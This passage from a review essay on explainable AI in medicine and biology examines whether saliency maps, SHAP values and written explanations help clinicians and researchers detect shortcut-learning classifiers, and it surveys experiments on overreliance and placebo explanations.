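Microsatellite instability, the target of the slide classifier in earlier sections, remained detectable in bowel cancer. This is encouraging for such classifiers, but the data were poorly divided. One hospital had supplied most of the samples with a known result, so one part of the data held over three-quarters of the patients.

A network can learn features that reveal which hospital a slide came from, even when it isn't trained to identify the hospital. *Biased data, biased AI* used the internal numbers of KimiaNet, a network trained to tell cancer types apart on TCGA slides, to identify the submitting institution with more than 86 per cent accuracy. The same architecture trained on non-medical images reached 70 per cent. Recovering the hospital from a network's internal numbers does not prove that the network uses it for its predictions, so the preserved-site test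 is stronger evidence.

### Dermatologists and altered skin images

Altered images can show whether a classifier relies on properties such as colour, which a heatmap can't. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were consumer smartphone apps.

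For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier scored as benign and one it scored as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of images in such pairs, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They first chose the one that looked more like melanoma and then described every difference in their own words. Because they were not given a list of suspected shortcuts, they could report ones that nobody had thought of.

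The most common difference was how dark the lesion was, and all the classifiers used it. They mostly treated darker pigment as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. In magnified images, which were absent from its training data, ModelDerm instead treated darker pigment as a sign of a benign lesion. A dermatologist can recognise this error at once. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and how pink it was.

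The team tested the last of these by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. One classifier, DeepDerm, scored pinker images as more benign, while another, Scanoma, scored them as more malignant. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the altered images. A change in lighting or camera settings could therefore change a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues think saliency maps would have missed most of what they found, because these maps highlight parts of an image and a tint covers all of it.

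Even after such an audit, the dermatologists couldn't always tell whether a feature was a shortcut. Guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't include brown spots on the surrounding skin, but these spots can indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk. Hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is, or its link to melanoma may be an accident of the data. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin.

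Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. Choosing the model whose reasons most resemble an expert's could therefore mean choosing a less accurate one.

The audit is the most encouraging of these cases for the second premise, but it required specially trained image generators and two specialists with time to study thousands of images. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap has much less to work with. The dermatologists could also report only what they noticed and could put into words, and the team warns that they may have missed patterns peculiar to AI.

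### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the X-ray study, the researchers already suspected a shortcut when they turned to the maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then trained models that relied on a shortcut as well as normal models, and confirmed the difference by adding the shortcut to clean images and counting how often the prediction changed.

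When an image contained the tag, saliency maps of the models that relied on the tag marked it. On hand X-rays, maps made from plain gradients had a visual similarity of 0.65 (1 means identical) to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even for someone looking for it.

The maps also produced false alarms. On hand X-rays, maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it (0.76) than when the model relied on it (0.71). A user who saw a bright patch over the tag could not have told whether the model relied on it without an experiment like swapping the letters.

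A user who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without it. The maps for such images did differ between the two kinds of model. On hand X-rays, their similarity was 0.37 for plain gradients and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. But a radiologist has only one model, so she can't compare its maps with those of a normal model, and nothing in the image would make her suspicious.

The team also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. The team warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influential examples are the training images that most affected the prediction.

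| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to clearly reject the shortcut model, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective against unknown shortcuts, which is a little harsher than the participants' ratings suggest. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the shortcut model a 3 and the normal model a 4, so the explanations made them somewhat more cautious about the shortcut model. However, a rating of 3 is unlikely to keep a faulty model out of a hospital. The participants were also not clinicians, and any who didn't know dog breeds had little knowledge to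 check a map against.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method can do this, which is useful for choosing a method. A good score does not show whether a person looking at the explanation will notice the shortcut.

### From an important gene to a cause of disease

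An explanation can be both faithful and plausible without supporting the conclusion that a gene helps to cause a disease. It is faithful if the model does rely on the gene, and plausible if the gene fits what is known about the disease, but a gene can meet both conditions without being a cause.

Here is an example with one gene. Half of all patients have chronic inflammation, and 80 per cent of them develop the disease, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The gene has no effect on the disease. It simply responds to inflammation, so it is on in 90 per cent of inflamed patients and in 10 per cent of the rest. A model that sees only the gene learns these probabilities:

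P(disease | gene on) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(disease | gene off) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The average prediction is 0.5, so SHAP gives the gene a value of +0.24 in a patient who has it on. This value is faithful, because the model uses nothing else. It is also plausible, since inflammation contributes to many diseases. Now suppose that a drug switches the gene on or off in everyone. The inflammation stays as it was, and so does the risk:

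P(disease | do(gene on)) = P(disease | do(gene off)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The notation "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets the gene's activity instead of observing it. If a company developed a drug against this gene because of its SHAP value, the drug would have no effect.

Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, use Pearl's ladder of causation, in which the first rung covers associations, the second the effects of interventions, and the third what would have happened under other circumstances. Most diagnostic AI is on the first rung. A trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without the AI system would move the system to the second rung, but it would show only whether using the system helps patients, not the role of any particular gene.

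Counterfactual images show only how the model's output would change, so they don't provide third-rung (counterfactual) evidence about the disease. For example, redrawing a skin lesion with less pigment can lower the melanoma score, but lightening the patient's skin would not cure a melanoma.

Boge and Mosig also object to letting experts decide whether an explanation is good. They argue that a scientific explanation must have testable consequences, and that expert approval is no substitute. Goh and colleagues call the expert the source of the only explanations that ultimately matter, but they too treat an important gene as a candidate for further testing, so they disagree with Boge and Mosig less than it seems.

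Boge and Mosig propose testing an explanation on the same tissue sample that the model classified. If a heatmap marks part of a slide, the researcher can hypothesise, for example, that the marked areas contain tumour, and then stain the sample for cancer-related genes or cut out the areas with a laser and look for mutations. For microsatellite instability, she could check whether the areas contain the immune cells that pathologists associate with it. Boge and Mosig found that several published explanations could be tested this way, but that nobody had done so systematically.

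Checking the tissue in the areas a map marks is clearly better than asking an expert whether the map looks right, because the result can prove the expert wrong. But this tests whether the explanation matches the biology, not whether it is faithful to what the model computed. An edge detector that outlined the tumour would pass regardless of the model's computation. Finding immune cells in the marked areas also would not show that those cells affect the disease.

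## Overreliance: what experiments with clinicians show

A pathologist can realise that a prediction was based on the stain and still approve it. The third premise of the control argument is that experts follow good outputs and reject bad ones. Researchers can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong. Most participants were clinicians, medical students or members of the public, and they usually worked through cases online, without a patient present.

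### What clinicians say and what they do

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that a model will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is how far the model changes what that person does. For example, a doctor who distrusts a model may still follow it because she has many cases left to review.

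The participants were nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in Britain, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They did this alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images. The team used questionnaires to measure trust. It measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

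If a sonographer estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220 and she changes her estimate to 210, the weight is 0.5. It is 0 if she ignores the model and 1 if she adopts its prediction.

The average weight was 0.65 when clinicians saw only the prediction and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. With only ten participants, all these changes could be due to chance. But they show how a questionnaire could mislead, since the answers suggest that the explanations made the clinicians warier, while their estimates moved, if anything, closer to the model's.

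Much of the older research measured only trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) searched for studies up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and made no difference in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies. One had two participants, and another did not clearly report how many it had.

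More trust is useful only if the model is reliable. One of the ten studies asked 41 practitioners about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. Earlier interviews by the same group suggest some reasons. Some doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed complicated or redundant, and others used them to confirm what they had already decided.

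### Counting the right errors

Even a study that observes behaviour can miss overreliance if it reports only average accuracy. Consider a hypothetical AI that classifies 100 patients as having a disease or not, and is right about 80 of them. Doctors follow its classifications more often when they come with an explanation, whether the classifications are right or wrong.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
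|---|---|---|
| Doctors follow the AI when it is right (80 patients) | 68 | 76 |
| Doctors follow the AI when it is wrong (20 patients) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (100 patients) | 80 | 84 |

Overreliance has risen by half, from 8 patients to 12, yet the doctors make more correct decisions. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right about only 60 patients, the explanation would reduce their correct decisions from 75 to 73. The explanation has no net effect when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. An explanation that improves accuracy in a trial can therefore reduce it in a hospital where the model performs worse.

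Some experiments cannot detect overreliance because the AI is never wrong in them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, so greater willingness to follow the AI could only improve accuracy. The study acknowledges this limitation and recommends testing different kinds of AI error.

To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare it with the AI prediction alone, not only with unaided clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Nearly all of the six-point gain came from the prediction, and the extra 0.8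 points from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

*Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* compared an explainable system with a standard AI without explanations. The explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, by 2.8 percentage points. But an average gain like this could still include losses on the cases the AI got wrong, as in the invented example.

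### Heatmaps that revealed the fault

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians AI advice, some of it deliberately bad. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

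Participants judged two patients without AI, and their 73 per cent accuracy on these served as the baseline. They then judged six patients with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the team had trained to be biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap marked the bones, whose low density is a sign of old age, instead of the lungs.

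The table shows how far accuracy rose above or fell below the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, but this was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, and even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss in place. These results do not show that heatmaps are useless. The biased predictions caused the loss, and there is no sign that the heatmaps made overreliance worse.

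The Hospitalist reports that the loss without heatmaps came mainly from a fall in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Jabbour told the publication that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them.

These heatmaps met the first premise better than most, since they marked features that the biased models used. Either the clinicians did not understand what the marks meant, in which case the second premise failed, or they understood and followed the prediction anyway. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but there is reason to suspect the first. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A doctor unaware of the problem might attribute a bright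 patch over the collarbone to imprecise software, and rely on her own reading of the X-ray or on the prediction.

The experiment may underestimate how well clinicians can detect a model's bias, because each participant saw only three cases from a biased model. A doctor who used the model for months might learn that it overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people. But in practice, a model's shortcuts are rarely as visible as a heatmap that misses the lungs altogether, and clinicians are busier on a shift than when they fill in an online survey. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure would probably compound such errors.

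### Correct reasons for wrong diagnoses

A written explanation can describe a patient accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. For example, it may correctly report a hazy area at the base of the lung and attribute it to pneumonia, although heart failure can also cause one. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how such explanations affect people who can read chest X-rays but are not specialist radiologists.

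The 85 participants, all doctors or medical students, each judged 80 X-rays. They saw the AI's suggested finding alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The team told participants they were using four different models, but the same classifier made all the predictions and was right 70 per cent of the time. A language component trained on radiology reports wrote the written explanations after receiving the classifier's prediction. Three radiologists rated how clinically correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7.

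Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were right 7.3 percentage points less often with the written explanation alone than with both the written explanation and the heatmap, and 6.2 points less often than with the heatmap alone.

Neither figure compares written explanations with no explanation, which is the comparison needed to show that explanations cause overreliance. The study's clearest evidence on this point comes from explanations that the radiologists had rated as relatively correct. When the advice was wrong, these explanations made participants 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with it than they were with no explanation. The true statements in the explanations did harm by lending support to a false diagnosis. Poorly rated explanations of wrong advice, by contrast, could help users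 notice the error.

Participants nevertheless preferred the written explanations. On average they ranked the text-only system best of the four and the heatmap-only system worst, although slightly more of them put the combination first (40 per cent, against 39 for text). They also believed the model with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. Doctors choosing a system for their hospital might therefore pick the one that misled them most.

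When the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice, text and heatmap together led to better decisions than either alone or no explanation. Perhaps the heatmap shows readers where to check the text's claim. The study was preregistered, but the team made many comparisons, and several differences passed only the usual 5 per cent threshold. Replication would be useful, especially for the advantage of combining text and heatmap.

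Language models can write fluent explanations, and members of the public can already consult them about a mole. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical backgrounds to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, both with and without AI advice. The advice was right for ten and wrong for two. Depending on their group, participants saw the AI's prediction with a confidence level and no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar cases with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a vision-language model. A separate network made the predictions, so nothing ensured that GPT-4V's reasons were faithful to how that network reached them.

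The table shows how AI advice changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's accuracy without it.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The method with the largest overall gain also caused the largest loss when the AI was wrong, as in the invented example. Compared with the prediction alone, the written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. With these figures, the reasons improve average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, and here it was right 83 per cent of the time. However, average accuracy gives equal weight to a missed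 melanoma and a needless visit to the doctor, although the missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

More than two-thirds of the 21.1-point loss also occurred when participants saw only the prediction. The extra loss from the written reasons was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and each participant judged only two cases with wrong advice. So the evidence that people follow wrong advice is much stronger than the evidence that language models make this worse.

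In one example, the AI called a harmless but abnormal mole a melanoma and gave the written reason that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Doctors do look for asymmetry as a sign of melanoma, but Xu and colleagues write that the explanation mistakenly matched this mole's features to such signs, and they consider reasons like this wrong but plausible to someone without medical training. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the AI was right, even low-quality written explanations persuaded people more than low-quality heatmaps or similar cases did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how doctors then have to find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of the wrong one.

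Explanations of wrong predictions do not always mislead lay people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study on radiology reports, some participants who had first answered incorrectly on their own switched to the correct answer after seeing an explanation of an incorrect AI prediction. The explanation may have prompted them to reconsider the case.

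### Whether expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and concluded that they were resilient to wrong advice. The physicians had a harder task than the lay participants. They saw photographs of skin diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the explanations, and no change was statistically significant.

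Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. Its abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same numbers of lay people and physicians as the preprint and draws the same contrast between the two groups. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu as explaining that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

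The preprint's figures do not establish this, though it is plausible. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. If their accuracy was similar on the cases the AI got wrong, it could have fallen by at most about 11.5 points. The lay participants started at 69.7 per cent, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

The low starting accuracy causes a second problem, because in most cases a physician could follow wrong advice without her accuracy changing. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician diagnoses ringworm, and the AI suggests eczema. If she switches to eczema, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy is unchanged because her first answer was also wrong. At an accuracy of 11.5 per cent, nearly nine in ten first diagnoses are wrong. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of overreliance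 than comparing their accuracy.

The physicians also made limited use of good advice. AI assistance raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points to about 33 per cent, far below the AI's own accuracy. They named the right disease among their three diagnoses in about 60 per cent of cases, so they seem to have listed many of the AI's correct suggestions second or third and left others out. A physician who is cautious about all advice will also resist some wrong advice, but the third premise requires her to distinguish good advice from wrong advice.

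The team gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, which makes the students a fairer comparison group than the public. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. "Deferential" participants, defined as those who were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, were also more common among the students (p = 0.037).

This definition does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5 per cent of the time would probably count as deferential. Physicians saw two or three cases with wrong advice on average, and she would get them all wrong with a probability of 0.885² = 78 per cent for two cases and 0.885³ = 69 per cent for three. A less knowledgeable student who ignores the AI is even more likely to count as deferential.

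The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with. Among the public, they scored 65.8 per cent without AI, compared with 72.5 per cent for the others. In Zewe's article, Xu concludes that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. He may be right, but part of the gap comes from how the deferential group was defined, because people who are good at judging moles are more likely to get one of the two wrong-advice cases right and so be excluded from the group.

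Physicians' first diagnoses improved most in accuracy with the prediction alone and least, by 17.7 points, with language-model reasons. The difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), so Zewe's report that clinicians did best with only a prediction is true only of the averages.

The written reasons did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the written reasons, and the advantage over other explanations held even when the AI was wrong. A physician whose confidence matches her accuracy knows better when to ask a colleague or order a biopsy. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians were wary of the language model and so thought harder about its reasons.

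Expertise may also reduce what people gain from good explanations. One study in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues gave advice about X-rays to 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. Some of the advice included marks on the image as an explanation. The marks improved the non-radiologists' diagnoses but did not significantly benefit the radiologists, who needed less help finding the abnormality.

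### Seeing the AI's answer first

Someone who sees the AI's answer before forming their own may stay close to it, a tendency called anchoring. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group made a decision, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The other made a decision with the advice visible, then reconsidered it after the advice disappeared. Both groups made two decisions per case and ended up with the same information.

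The order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of final decisions for the public (p = 0.650) or the physicians (p = 0.572). Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential participants in most conditions. Among the public, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group given language-model reasons. The definition of deference is poor, but its flaws matter less in this comparison because random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled.

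In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues state that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, they write more cautiously that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the figures better. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is a sensible precaution, but their results on final accuracy give it little support.

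### Colleagues who react differently

Explanations can change what individual clinicians do even when they have no clear average effect. In the ultrasound study, participants' average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 days with predictions and 14.3 days when explanations were added. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without them.

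Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often each participant's estimate agreed with the model's. After participants saw explanations, average agreement rose only from 70 to 73 per cent, but one participant's rose from 49 to 98 per cent and another's fell from 97 to 69. Two participants agreed with the model every time in both stages, so a hospital that relied on either of them to oversee the model would have an overseer who never overruled it.

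Nothing the team knew about the participants beforehand, such as their age, experience or opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them had usually improved more (the correlation between perceived helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). This suggests that clinicians can tell when explanations help them, but the preference for misleading texts in the X-ray study suggests the opposite.

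The difference may lie in the models. The ultrasound model had an average error of 9.4 days, so a sonographer could improve by copying it. A sonographer who copied it more often because of the explanations would have found them helpful and become more accurate, without correctly judging any of the model's outputs. The X-ray model was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so copying it was more likely to be a mistake.

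An estimate in days is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues define overreliance as relying on the model when the participant's own estimate was better, and under-reliance as ignoring the model when its estimate was better. Reliance was appropriate in the remaining cases, which made up 65.8 per cent of estimates with predictions alone and 69.2 per cent with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance, as expected when the model's estimates are usually better.

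The study has limits beyond its ten participants. Explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements and were not trained to judge it by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work.

### From clinics to laboratories

The pathologists in one of the studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed were the participants closest to laboratory researchers. They and other professionals in the field saw which areas of a tissue image had led to predictions with high or low confidence. About 70 per cent agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10 per cent disagreed. This reported trust does not show whether the pathologists would have followed a wrong prediction.

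Clinical results probably overstate the danger of overreliance for biologists in some respects. Participants in the X-ray study spent about 40 seconds on each image, whereas a biologist can spend a week on a list of genes, read about each one and rerun the model on other data. Biologists also usually test a gene in an experiment before anyone treats a patient based on the result.

Xu argues that physicians resist bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis to compare them with. If so, a biologist can't count on the same defence, even if she knows far more about genes than a physician does about skin. A physician can look at a rash and form her own opinion before reading the AI's, but nobody can name a tumour subtype by looking at 5,000 gene-expression values. The biologist's knowledge lets her judge the gene list, but she may not be able to judge the prediction itself.

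Correct explanations seem likely to cause the same harm in biomedical research. A classifier that assigns a tumour to the wrong subtype may explain its prediction with a gene that really is active in that tumour and linked to that subtype. The biologist can confirm both facts and become more confident in the wrong answer, much as the doctors did with accurate descriptions of an X-ray.

An experiment with biologists could test this directly. Researchers would train some classifiers on real signs of disease and others on traces of the laboratory batch, then give each biologist predictions from both kinds. Half the biologists would see only the predictions, and the other half would also see the top-ranked genes. The researchers could then count how many batch-dependent predictions each group accepted and how many sound ones it rejected.

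## What the name "explainable" adds

An experiment in which only half of a group of biologists see a model's top-ranked genes would show whether explanations increase overreliance, but not why. The biologists who see the genes might be more willing to accept a wrong prediction because of the particular genes listed, because they received any explanation at all, or because they know the model is explainable.

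Excess trust needs a different remedy depending on its cause. If misleading explanations cause it, better explanations will reduce it. If people trust a model more whenever it comes with an explanation, better explanations may not help. If the word "explainable" is enough, people can trust a model more before they have seen any explanation. Several classifiers in earlier sections come from papers with the word in their titles. A researcher who downloads one has read the word, but may never look at an explanation for her own samples.

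### Separating the three causes

To isolate the name, researchers could show three groups of experts the same outputs from the same model. They would describe the model plainly to one group. They would call it explainable to another group but show no explanation, and the remaining group would get both the name and a real explanation. A fourth group, with a placebo explanation that sounds like a reason but contains no information, would separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

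| What the group gets | Wrong outputs accepted | Change from the row above | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 30% | | |
| The name only | 36% | +6 | Name |
| The name and a placebo explanation | 44% | +8 | Presence of an explanation |
| The name and a real explanation | 40% | −4 | Content |

Most studies compare only the top and bottom rows. Here, that comparison would show that explanations increased overreliance by 10 points. A hospital might then remove the explanations, even though their content was the only thing that helped.

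No published experiment seems to have compared the same model with no label, with the name "explainable" alone, and with explanations. One reason may be the sample size required. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 36 per cent in the share of wrong outputs accepted, each group would need to judge about 960 wrong outputs, and more if each person judges several. The name-only group may also wonder where the explanations are, and telling them that the developers have looked at the explanations would give them another reason to trust the model.

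The design is feasible with specialists. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes a simulated-use study of lung nodule assessment that combined two kinds of introductory tutorial with black-box and explainable output. To test the effect of the name, a study could replace the tutorials with two descriptions of the model, a plain one and one that calls it explainable.

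### Explanations that hide the problem

The clearest evidence about content comes from a study of 41 law students. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They made it use race and gender, which the students had said such a model should ignore. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

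| What the students saw | Same output as the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the preferred inputs | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the preferred inputs | 98.2% | 88% |

The preferred inputs were previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The misleading explanations could leave out race and still reproduce nearly all the model's outputs because other inputs are correlated with race. The same could happen with a tumour classifier that has learned to recognise the hospital. Rules based on genes whose measured values differ between hospitals could match almost every output without mentioning the hospital. Users could not detect this omission from a high agreement score, which is a problem for any plan to report such scores to them.

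All the students who saw an explanation read the same introduction to it, so neither the name nor the presence of an explanation can account for these differences. Each group had only about ten students, which makes the percentages imprecise, but the gap between 10 and 88 per cent is too large to dismiss. However, the students' answers did not affect any real defendant's bail.

### Explanations without information

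People may also trust an explanation that tells them nothing. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an older experiment at a library photocopier. When someone asked to go first with a few pages without giving a reason, 60 per cent of people agreed. This rose to 94 per cent with the reason "because I'm in a rush", and to 93 per cent with the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

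Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with an IT background a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calorie needs and how certain the system was.

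| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how the algorithm reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebo worked about as well as the real explanation. More people felt they understood the algorithm with the placebo, although it contained no information about the algorithm. But chance alone would produce a difference as large as 0 against 4 about 9 per cent of the time. The placebo also had some content, because it included the promise that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation". All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

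*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that proposes which settings to try next when each trial is expensive. Its 213 participants reported more trust with an explanation than without one, and whether the explanation was a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language made no significant difference (p = 0.26). This is consistent with the presence of an explanation mattering more than its form, but all three were real explanations, so participants may have trusted the system more because of what they learned.

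In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants accepted a deliberately less accurate AI more readily if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The paper associates this kind of control with trust that matches the system's competence. But greater acceptance of a worse system looks more like trust that exceeds its competence, unless the participants were also correcting its mistakes.

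### Explanations that lower trust

A bad explanation can make a model seem less accurate than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations did not make sense.

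This seems to contradict the nutrition study, but the two kinds of bad explanation differ in how specific they are. Someone who sees a classifier highlight the wrong part of a photograph can tell that something is wrong, while a sentence such as "the algorithm takes your age into account" is too vague to disagree with. If that explains the conflicting results, an expert is safer with an explanation specific enough for them to notice errors. A SHAP ranking of genes is specific, but only a biologist who knows those genes could notice an error in it.

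Explanations do not reliably increase clinicians' trust either, as the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues and the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues found.

### The white-box paradox

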